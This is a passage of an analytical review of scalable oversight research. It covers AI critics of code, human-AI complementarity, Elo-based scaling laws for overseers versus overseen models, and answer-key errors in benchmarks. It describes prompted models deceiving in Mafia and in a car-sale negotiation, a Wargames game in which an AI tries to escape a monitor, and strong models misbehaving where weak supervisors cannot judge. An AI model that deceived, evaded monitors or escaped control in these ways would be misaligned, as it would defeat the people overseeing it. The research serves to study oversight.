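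CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". This is direct evidence that unaided evaluators had been approving faulty outputs during real training.

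CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, so a developer has to choose a balance between the two. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer inventions, so their main contribution was removing false claims.

Most of the training programs contained a planted bug, but invented flaws do more harm when bugs are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 programs are faulty, and a critic catches 80% of the faulty ones but invents a serious flaw in 20% of the sound ones. An evaluator who believed every critique would reject 40 faulty programs and 190 sound ones. McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques rather than people's final verdicts on the programs, so their results don't show how often invented flaws would lead people to reject sound programs.

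### Assistance for people who check facts

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* both gave uncertain cases to people and helped those people judge them. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. An AI rater with web search was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and majority votes among people 80.6%.

The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while majority votes among unaided people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes on those sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

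The researchers then tried nine forms of assistance on the uncertain sentences. Only showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, improved accuracy significantly. Accuracy rose from 71.3% unaided to 79.3% with this evidence when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, people relied on it too much and did significantly worse than unaided raters, which cancelled the benefit overall. Showing the AI's arguments for both verdicts, as in a short debate, avoided this over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, whether the AI had been right or wrong.

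When people were shown the evidence, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this rise, because the assisted ratings came later from the same pool of raters. In a still later round, unaided raters had improved enough to bring overall accuracy to 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

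Help that points to sources has also worked in legal review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a court judgment. They were 5.3 points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster with an assistant that supplied citations.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger study, gives reason for caution. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. One assistant, based on Claude Sonnet, offered three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. The other, based on Gemini, split the task into smaller questions and filled in answers where its confidence was high.

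| | Unaided people | Three answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. This is a substantial loss for oversight, because an evaluator adds nothing by agreeing with the model on easy cases. The researchers caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

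They also tested the other half of DeepMind's approach, which is to choose between the human's and the model's answers after both have answered. Picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. Across 260 set-ups, the best selection method for each averaged 0.3 points below the human or the model, whichever was more accurate. The methods mostly relied on the human's and the model's confidence, which was a poor guide to who was right.

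### Once the model outperforms the assisted evaluator

DeepMind's method improves on the AI rater only as long as people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. A better AI would be uncertain less often and might also be right more often when it was uncertain. Once its accuracy on those cases passed the assisted raters' 84.5%, giving them the cases would lower overall accuracy. The researchers call complementarity "a moving target" because the raters changed, but it also changes as the AI improves.

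In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who read a debate were right 57.6% of the time. Five commercial models that answered the same kind of questions without a debate scored between 85% and 93%, and even GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 86%. Participants would have done much better by copying any of these models. This fits Recchia and colleagues' finding that simple forms of assistance had no overall advantage over deferring to the AI.

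That comparison assumes the model answers honestly, and researchers developed debate for models they can't trust to do so. A judge who is less accurate than the model can still provide a useful training signal if truthful arguments win more often than false ones. Debate therefore depends on whether truthful arguments keep this advantage as models become more persuasive.

Some evidence suggests that assistance can narrow the gap. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of debate grew with the debaters' skill. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge remained reliable even after the solver overtook it at mathematics. But Khan and colleagues' experiment relied on verified quotations, and the 2026 experiment relied on problems with definite answers and a judge that could solve two-thirds of them itself. Neither tested people who could check almost nothing for themselves.

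*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closer to that case. Models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people, and were equally persuasive for both when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were less successful only with people who were already confident of the truth, and 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. True claims also had a smaller advantage when models argued than when people did, and the researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. The conversations had no opposing debater, so they don't show how much of the advantage a good opponent could restore.

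## Fitted curves for oversight success against the capability gap

Assistance that works at today's capability gap may fail at a wider one. Most oversight experiments cover only a few gap sizes, so they give little basis for a forecast. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast oversight success in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured how often weaker language models succeeded in overseeing stronger ones, fitted lines to the results, and extended the lines to gaps wider than any they had tested. They based this approach on the numerical safety limits used in other industries. The United States, for example, requires nuclear reactors to keep the risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

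### Two ratings for each model

The experiments are games between an overseer, which tries to catch or stop its opponent, and an overseen model, which tries to get past it. Engels and colleagues call the roles "Guard" and "Houdini". Every model plays every other model in both roles, much as in the grid experiments on error detection. But the models in the grid were trying to answer correctly, while the overseen models here are instructed to defeat the overseer.

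The researchers convert the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the overseen model's is H, then:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 100 points below its opponent wins 36% of games, one rated 200 points below wins 24%, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%. These win rates depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change them. Reward models use the same formula on a different scale, where a one-point difference in reward equals about 174 Elo points.

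Each model gets two ratings per game, one for each role, because a model can be good at noticing deception but poor at deceiving. A computer searches for the ratings whose predicted win rates best fit the observed ones. With 14 models, this reduces 196 win rates to 28 ratings.

That reduction assumes that a result depends only on each side's skill, not on the particular pairing. The grid experiments give some reason to doubt this, because models there were more likely to overlook errors made by models from their own family. Two overseers with the same rating could therefore have quite different chances against the same opponent.

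### From general ability to skill at one game

To make predictions about models that had never played a game, the researchers needed to link game ratings to general ability, which they measured by each model's Chatbot Arena rating, based on users' votes. They expected the link to have three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. Once a model plays as well as possible, further ability adds nothing, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

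With g for general ability, the curve is:

| General ability | Rating at the game |
|---|---|
| g below g₁ | E₁ |
| g between g₁ and g₂ | E₁ + α × (g − g₁) |
| g above g₂ | E₁ + α × (g₂ − g₁) |

The four parameters are the lowest game rating E₁, the thresholds g₁ and g₂, and the slope α. Suppose E₁ is 0, the thresholds are 1,150 and 1,300, and α is 2, so each extra point of general rating between the thresholds adds two points to the game rating. A model with a general rating of 1,100 would then have a game rating of 0, one with 1,200 would have 100, and any model above 1,300 would have 300. Engels and colleagues call this the "double ReLU" curve because it is the difference between two ReLUs, functions that stay at zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line.

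The researchers tested the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then landing on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model received the rules and wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The resulting ratings were roughly flat for weak models, rose for stronger ones, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. Some weak models departed from this pattern, which the researchers attribute partly to Chatbot Arena being an imperfect measure of ability.

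This is a fair check that the curve can describe a game, but the upper plateau was almost guaranteed because no player can improve on a perfect strategy. There may be no perfect strategy for detecting deception, or there may be one that current models are far from reaching.

For the oversight games, the researchers therefore used the data to choose between a straight line, a line with a plateau at one end or the other, and the full curve. Their criterion penalizes each extra parameter, so they included a plateau only if it made the data at least about 2.7 times as likely. With at most 14 models per game, a real plateau could easily fail that test, particularly if it begins just above the strongest model.

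### Mafia, Debate, code inspection and Wargames

In the party game Mafia, the overseer plays five villagers and the overseen model plays one secret member of the Mafia. At night the Mafia player eliminates someone, and during the day all the players discuss who it might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. Both sides' ratings rose with general ability, but the overseers' rose more steeply, so greater ability helped more with detection than with deception.

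Debate took its usual form of three rounds of argument, with the overseer as a judge who couldn't see any source text. The main results use 20 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Stronger judges did better, while the debaters' rating stayed flat as their ability rose. This is expected, because both debaters count as the overseen side, and a stronger model argues better both for the truth and against it. Two other question sets gave a similar pattern. On a fourth, BoolQ, neither side's rating changed much with ability.

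In the code-inspection game, one model puts a hidden flaw into a working program and another says whether the program looks suspicious. This game had the worst slopes for oversight, because the overseen models' rating rose steeply with general ability while the overseers' rating hardly rose. Overseers still had the advantage among the models tested, and even the strongest overseen models won little more than half of their games against the weakest overseers.

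Wargames is interactive fiction about a company close to building an AI as capable as people. The overseen model plays the company's AI and tries to escape, the overseer plays a monitor that tries to prevent this, and a third model narrates. In each of five rounds, each player submits a list of actions and the narrator decides what happens. At the end, the narrator rules on whether the AI has escaped. The overseers' rating rose with general ability, while the overseen models' rating was mostly flat.

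Engels and colleagues had expected stronger models to be better at escaping. To see if this would appear under different rules, they limited the number of actions and told the narrator to be strict, but the fitted line stayed mostly flat. Weaker and stronger models used similar mixes of strategies, which may explain why the stronger ones didn't win more often.

The narrator is another possible explanation. It was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also one of the contestants, and it reused details across stories. In 12% of them, for example, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma. A narrator that tends to repeat the same story may give a clever plan and an ordinary one the same ending.

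From these results, the researchers conclude that developers should look for oversight methods in which the overseer has an advantage over an equally able opponent and general ability adds more to the overseer's skill than to the opponent's. This advice depends only on which line is higher and which is steeper, so it is more reliable than any particular percentage.

### Chains of overseers

One way to cope with a wide gap is to cross it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, developers trust the stronger model and have it oversee a third, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They assume that one failure anywhere ruins the whole chain, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each of the n steps:

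P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps makes each one easier, because the overseer and the model it oversees are closer in ability, but it also creates more opportunities to fail. The best number of steps depends on the general gap and the task gap. The general gap is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. The task gap is the final model's rating as the overseen player minus the first overseer's rating as the overseer.

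When both slopes are 1 and all steps are equal, the overseer's lead at each step is:

lead = general gap − task gap − (general gap / n)

Suppose the general gap is 400 and the task gap is 0:

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
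| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Two steps are best, but they raise the chance of success by less than eight percentage points. Even this gain depends on the generous assumption that the game strongly favors the overseer. A task gap of 0 at a general gap of 400 means that an overseer would beat an equally able opponent 91% of the time. Without this advantage, the task gap would also be 400, and one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

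The paper finds that widening the general gap makes oversight easier if the task gap stays the same, which looks paradoxical. In the example, doubling the general gap to 800 while keeping the task gap at 0 would raise the best chance of success from 58% to about 88%. But this means switching to a different game, in which the overseer's advantage over an equal is 800 points instead of 400. If the game stays the same and the final model improves by 400 points, the task gap also grows to 400. The best chain then has four steps and succeeds 33% of the time. This is the relevant comparison for a developer whose models are improving.

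For games that favour the overseer very heavily, the researchers prove that the best number of steps approaches one step per 174 points of general gap. For the four games they studied, they searched for the best number by computer, up to 20 steps.

### Estimates for a gap of 400 points

The success rates below are for the best chain the search found at a general gap of 400 points. For comparison, the last column gives the rate an overseer with no skill could reach in a single step.

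| Game | Overseer's rating as ability grows | Overseen model's rating as ability grows | Estimated success | Success without skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% | 37.5% or 46.7% |
| Code inspection | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% | At least 50% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% | Close to zero, according to the researchers |

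Engels and colleagues point out that a judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin. The estimate for Debate is 1.7 points higher than that, even though Debate appears to be far ahead. With only 20 questions, a judge's score can easily be 20 points away from its true accuracy, so the estimate is no evidence that the judge would do better than chance.

If stronger debaters are no harder to judge, as the flat line suggests, a single step has the same chance of success at any gap, and extra steps only add chances to fail. The 51.7% is then roughly the accuracy of the first judge, and a better first judge would raise it. Stronger debaters would not lower it, which is encouraging if the line stays flat for much stronger debaters, but a chain of oversight starts poorly when its first judge is barely more accurate than chance.

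The researchers write that random players almost never win the other three games, but judging by the rules, this seems wrong for two of them, Mafia and code inspection. Villagers who agreed to eliminate a random player each day would win 37.5% of Mafia games that open with a day and 46.7% of those that open with a night. In code inspection, every program that reaches the overseer contains a flaw, so an overseer that tossed a coin would catch half of them, and one that called every program suspicious would never lose.

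The fitted lines therefore predict that overseers will do much worse than they could by ignoring their opponent. This is possible, because a persuasive opponent can push an overseer below chance. But an overseer that kept losing so badly could switch to guessing at random. The Elo formula can't account for this, because its predicted chance of success keeps falling towards zero as the gap widens.

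The code-inspection game also never rewards an overseer for accepting a sound program, so the overseer's rating partly reflects how readily it suspects programs. Adding sound programs and scoring overseers on balanced accuracy would correct this.

### Lines that run past the data

The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1,377 (a version of GPT-4o), so the widest gap in the data is 274 points. A gap of 400 is about one and a half times as wide. Even if the weakest model were the first overseer, the final model would be 126 points above the strongest one tested. With a stronger first overseer, most or all of the chain would lie outside the data.

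The starting point also matters because, when the two slopes differ, the gap alone doesn't determine the result. In code inspection, the overseen models' line starts lower but climbs faster, so a gap of 400 favours the overseer more between weak models than between strong ones. As the gap grows, the best chain at first gets longer, but once the overseen models' line has risen far enough above the overseers', a single step is best. Each of the four percentages applies to a particular first overseer and a gap of 400.

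The extrapolation is weakest for code inspection. In the games that the models played, overseers won about half the time or more, even when the weakest faced the strongest, so the 10.0% comes from the extended lines. Engels and colleagues also found that stronger models won more often because more of their attempts produced a program that met the game's other requirements. Among those programs, the overseer was no more likely to miss a stronger model's flaw. This improvement has to end once nearly every attempt meets the requirements, and the line should then flatten. The estimates use lines that never flatten, although the researchers had designed their curve to allow for flattening.

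Researchers could now test whether lines fitted to weaker models also hold for stronger ones, since most of the oversight games took place between February and April 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test for reward over-optimization, and a formula they had fitted to small samples correctly predicted the results for much larger ones.

The general ratings are a further source of error. They come from Chatbot Arena voters, who choose the reply they prefer, so they partly measure approval rather than ability. A model that learns to please voters gets a higher rating without necessarily becoming better at detecting or practising deception. Such errors usually make fitted slopes too shallow, and they can also distort the comparison between games if some games depend more than others on the qualities voters like.

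### What the games leave out

The overseen models deceived or tried to escape because they were instructed to, and one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused so often that the researchers left it out of Wargames. A model that had learned to deceive during training might be far better at it than one prompted to deceive. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this and say they couldn't retrain most of the models because many were proprietary. In Wargames, describing an escape is also much easier than carrying one out, so the game could overstate the danger even if prompted models are worse at deceiving than trained ones.

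The product formula assumes that the steps are independent. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time if the steps are independent. The chain's success rate can be as high as 76% if the steps tend to fail together, and as low as 52% if they tend to fail on different occasions. The range widens quickly with more steps. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time give a success rate of 35% if they are independent, but anywhere from 0% to 90% if they are not.

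Real steps would almost certainly affect one another. An overseer with a subtle fault that its own overseer missed might be less able to find the same fault in its successor, or less inclined to report it. The researchers note that these dependencies could make errors accumulate or shrink. Their experiments covered only single steps.

A more basic difficulty is that winning an oversight game doesn't make the losing model trustworthy. In a chain, each success is supposed to turn an untrusted model into one that can oversee the next. But villagers who identify the Mafia player have only removed an opponent, and a monitor that prevents an escape has only contained one. Finding out that a model is deceptive is a reason not to make it an overseer. The chain also needs a training method that uses the overseer's verdicts to produce an honest successor, and win rates don't measure how well that method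 works.

### As a probability of losing control

Engels and colleagues propose that, with more realistic games, their method could estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test after calculating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was less than 3 in 100,000. They see a need for such a figure because the expert estimates they cite vary so widely, from negligible (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 10–20% (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and higher.

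They also extend the idea to repeated risks. If control fails with probability p each time a new model goes through the process, and the process happens once every τ years, then the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50% is:

half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

With one new model a year, a 10% risk each time gives a half-life of about 6.6 years, and a 1% risk gives about 69 years. Under this formula, releasing powerful models less often could be as valuable as making each one safer. But the formula uses the same risk for every new model, and the researchers' results suggest that the risk would grow as models improve.

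The proposal has an advantage over informal estimates, because anyone who disagrees with the resulting probability can say which slope, starting advantage or assumption is wrong. But the figures from the four games are far from such a probability, and the researchers don't present them as one. One minus the success rate gives a failure rate of 48% for Debate and 87% to 91% for the other three games. In Debate, a failure means a judge picked the wrong answer to a question.

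The overseen models in these games are told to try to defeat oversight, so even improved games could at most give the chance that oversight fails when a model is trying to defeat it. The risk of losing control also depends on how likely a real model is to try, which these games cannot measure. If that chance were 10% and oversight then failed 90% of the time, the combined risk would be 9%. Other safeguards, such as limits on what the model can access, might lower that risk, and repeated attempts would raise it.

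Measuring small risks directly would also take many games. Supporting a failure rate below 3 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 consecutive games without a failure. In Wargames, each pair of models played 50 games, and an overseer that won all 50 could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%. A fitted curve avoids the need for so many games by combining results from many pairings, but its estimate of a small probability then depends on the curve's shape, and the data provide little evidence about whether that shape is right so far out. These problems matter much less when comparing two oversight methods on the same models, which seems the best use of the technique for now.

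### Negotiations between unequal models

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested oversight in bargaining with models of unequal strength, though it fitted no curve. One model tried to sell a used car to another. The seller had private information that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, and it had instructions to hide this. The buyer had only the public facts, such as the mileage and the usual price range. In some negotiations, a small third model read the seller's private reasoning and messages and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. The models ranged from Qwen2B to the much larger Qwen235B and Kimi K2.6, and each combination ran 100 negotiations.

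Warnings from the monitor made buyers more cautious. When Qwen27B was buying from Qwen235B, it walked away from about 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with it. When the seller also knew about the monitor, the rate rose to 56%, although the monitor flagged 109 deceptions, about as many as the 103 it flagged before.

Warnings helped weak buyers less. After a warning, Qwen2B still bought the car from Qwen235B more than half the time. Many of the deals made after warnings were also well above a fair price. An overseer has to notice deception and then respond to it sensibly, and these buyers often failed to respond sensibly even when the monitor had detected the deception for them. An Elo rating based on wins and losses would combine the two skills, so it couldn't show which one had failed as the gap widened.

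The monitor flagged 179 deceptions when Qwen2B sold to a copy of itself, but only 83 when Qwen235B did. Coffey and colleagues suggest the larger model may have hidden its deception better. If so, a small monitor would eventually become useless, and an adequate one might have to be stronger than the model it checks. They call this the "supervision paradox".

Their evidence for this is thin. They checked 60 of the alerts by hand and found that 35% of those about Qwen2B were false, often because the small model had become confused about its role, compared with 10% of those about Qwen235B. Adjusting for this reduces the counts to about 116 and 75. Some of the remaining difference could come from deceptions the monitor missed, but how many it missed is unknown because the researchers checked only negotiations in which it had raised an alert. They also note that they ran no significance tests.

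Coffey and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Yang and colleagues (2025) that looked at the gap more directly. Strong models appeared to behave as their weak supervisors wanted while misbehaving in areas the supervisors couldn't judge, and this became more common as the gap grew. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) concerns a different safeguard, a lie detector that flags suspicious responses while developers label training data.

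### Putting people on the curve

No human evaluators took part in the four oversight games or the car negotiations. In the negotiation study, people only audited the monitor's alerts. Both studies therefore leave out the most important link in a real chain of oversight, since the first overseer would presumably be a person or a model that people had checked.

Human overseers could easily be given Elo ratings, which need only a record of wins and losses. Relating those ratings to general ability is harder, because Chatbot Arena doesn't rate people, and a person who is far behind a model at mathematics may be ahead of it at judging whether a business plan will work. It would be simpler to leave people off the general scale and have the same group oversee a series of increasingly strong models. The slope of their success rate would then show how quickly a fixed level of human skill falls behind.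 The recent debate experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 gives one point on that line. Measuring the slope would require running the experiment with both weaker and stronger debaters, using the same kind of judges, questions and time limits.

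## Measurement when no trusted answer key exists

To plot how a fixed group of people fares against increasingly strong models, researchers need a reliable record of which answers were right. For most tests, experts write this record in advance, as an answer key. Once models become more accurate than the experts, the key becomes the least reliable part of the measurement. The usual sign is that a model's answer differs from the key and reviewers find that the model's answer is correct.

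### Models that correct the key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are mostly numbers that nobody could guess, so the researchers could grade a model's answer by comparing it with the contributor's own solution. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each.

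The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When asked, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The one remaining failure was on a question whose intended solution does not strictly follow its terms, and no other model solved that question either.

A review that starts from a model's apparent mistakes can only raise its score. If Astra's answer had matched a wrong solution, nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. Two independent calculations rarely reach the same wrong number, but some contributors had used AI tools on their problems, so a shared mistake is possible. The sample is also small, and with 49 right out of 50, Astra's true success rate on such problems could plausibly be as low as 89%.

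Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions in dozens of subjects, has a more serious problem with its key. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report that they kept a question only if leading models failed it, and then sent it to human reviewers. But if a question's key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

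The human review was too light to correct this. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading based on published literature. HLE's makers ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%.

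In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 as published, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring. Even so, leading models scored about 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The auditors confirmed or repaired 72% of the exam, so any higher score on the full set must include questions whose answers they couldn't verify. Experts made the final decisions, but the auditors also used models' repeated attempts as evidence about which answers to trust, so the new key is not fully independent of the models it will grade.

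In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, including HLE's physics questions. They examined 152 answers marked wrong on the three benchmarks drawn from public sources and attributed only four to errors by the model. Automatic graders caused some of the others. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

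The corrected scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmarks written by experts look dramatic:

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of 70 |

The HLE figure is the hardest to interpret. The auditors examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and they removed flawed questions instead of repairing them. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores zero would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%. Removing unsound questions is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved corrected versions. CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence because the auditors repaired 29 of its questions and dropped only one.

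### Why a 5% error rate spoils a 95% score

If the answer key for a 100-question test is wrong on five questions, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that gives the key's wrong answers on those five and gets 90 of the other 95 right also scores 95%. A score of 95% is therefore consistent with any true accuracy from 90% to 100%.

High scores are not reassuring when the answer key contains errors. If the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must match at least two of the wrong answers, perhaps because it has memorized the test or shares a common misconception. Its true accuracy is at most 98%, yet it ranks above the perfect model.

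If an unreliable answer key makes scores uncertain by five points in either direction, that matters little when one model scores 40% and another 60%, but it makes a ranking meaningless when the best models are within two points of each other. Adding questions of the same quality doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the key, not the sample size.

### How many trusted labels an AI evaluator can replace

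One response is to collect a small number of very careful judgments and leave the rest to an AI evaluator. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much this can reduce the number of careful judgments needed.

An evaluator's approval rate alone is a poor estimate of a model's accuracy. In the earlier worked example, it was 2.5 points too high for the weaker model and 6 points too low for the stronger one. A developer can correct for this by measuring the error on outputs that also have trusted labels:

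estimated accuracy = approval rate on the large set + (true accuracy − approval rate on the labelled set)

The correction makes the estimate right on average, however biased the evaluator is. But the developer has to estimate the correction from a small sample, so it adds noise of its own. A refinement gives the evaluator's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With unlimited free verdicts, the number of trusted labels needed for a given precision becomes:

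labels with the evaluator = labels without it × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the truth. If ρ² is 0.5, the developer needs half as many labels.

Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the evaluator agrees with the truth no more often than the model is right. An AI evaluator can then at best halve the number of trusted labels needed, even if it judges millions of outputs for free. This limit applies whenever the evaluator fails to beat the deference baseline, meaning that a developer would get verdicts at least as accurate by accepting every output.

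The theorem also assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong and that the evaluator agrees with the truth at least half the time. It assumes that the trusted labels are correct and that the developer chooses at random which outputs receive them. Finally, the estimate must be unbiased, meaning right on average whatever the evaluator's error rates are.

The proof has two steps. First, Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that no such method can beat the weighted correction. The evaluator's verdicts explain a share ρ² of the variation in whether outputs are right, and only trusted labels can resolve the rest. They then search for the largest possible ρ² over every combination of model accuracy, agreement rate and catch rate that meets the condition. The value rises towards its limit when the evaluator catches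 every error and is exactly as accurate as the model. If x is that shared accuracy, then:

ρ² = (2x − 1) / (2x)

This is one third when x is 75%, and it approaches one half as x approaches 100%.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are wrong. An equally accurate evaluator makes 10 mistakes when judging them. In the best case, it catches all 10 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 10 right answers that it rejects. Half of its 20 rejections are then false alarms, but without trusted labels the developer can't tell what share of the rejections are mistaken.

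Ordinary evaluators save far fewer trusted labels. Measuring an accuracy near 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,825 trusted labels, and the perfect error-catcher could almost halve that number. The evaluator from the worked example, which catches 30% of the stronger model's errors and rejects 10% of its right answers, has a ρ² of 0.02 and reduces the number of labels only to about 1,790. The savings shrink as the model becomes harder to judge. With the weaker model, the same evaluator's ρ² was 0.27, so it could replace about a quarter of the labels.

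Relying on the evaluator alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose the evaluator answers 80% of some yes-or-no questions correctly and marks models by whether they agree with it. Models A and B both get that 80% right. Model A also gets a quarter of the remaining questions right, for a true accuracy of 85%, while Model B gets three quarters of them right, for 95%. Model A agrees with the evaluator on 95% of all the questions and Model B on 85%, so the better model gets the lower mark because it is right more often where the evaluator is wrong.

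Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that experts had judged. The best possible saving stayed below a factor of two in almost every pairing, except when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. An evaluator that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many can save up to a factor of 20. The limit therefore matters least where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. The theory also assumes that outputs are chosen at random for labelling, which a developer can avoid by sampling some kinds of output more heavily. But when they split MMLU by subject, the savings within a subject still rarely passed a factor of two.

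The theorem concerns estimates of a model's average accuracy, so an evaluator that saves few labels may still catch important individual errors. The theorem also rests on the optimistic assumption that someone can supply correct labels. Where experts can't, there are no correct labels to use in correcting the evaluator.

### Limiting the evaluator's possible error rates

A developer who accepts a little bias can avoid the limit on unbiased estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by bounding how bad the evaluator could plausibly be.

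If a developer knows the evaluator's error rates, a little algebra turns its rejections into an estimate of the model's failure rate:

failure rate = (share of all outputs rejected − share of right outputs rejected) / (catch rate − share of right outputs rejected)

The evaluator in the worked example rejects 11% of the stronger model's outputs. If it catches 30% of wrong outputs and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones, the formula gives the correct failure rate of 5%. But if the developer wrongly believes that the evaluator rejects 9% of right outputs, the estimate rises to 9.5%, and at 11% it falls to zero. A few dozen trusted labels can't establish the evaluator's error rates to within one percentage point, so the estimated failure rate can be far off.

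Shen and colleagues estimate the failure rate and the evaluator's two error rates together, choosing the combination that makes all the observed verdicts most likely. They restrict the error rates to ranges that are set by the trusted labels and narrow as the number of labels grows. This keeps the estimate from drifting to implausible values when labels are scarce. The basic method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%. A version that let the error rates vary with the evaluator's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% against the strongest alternative, roughly the reduction that 40% more labels would achieve.

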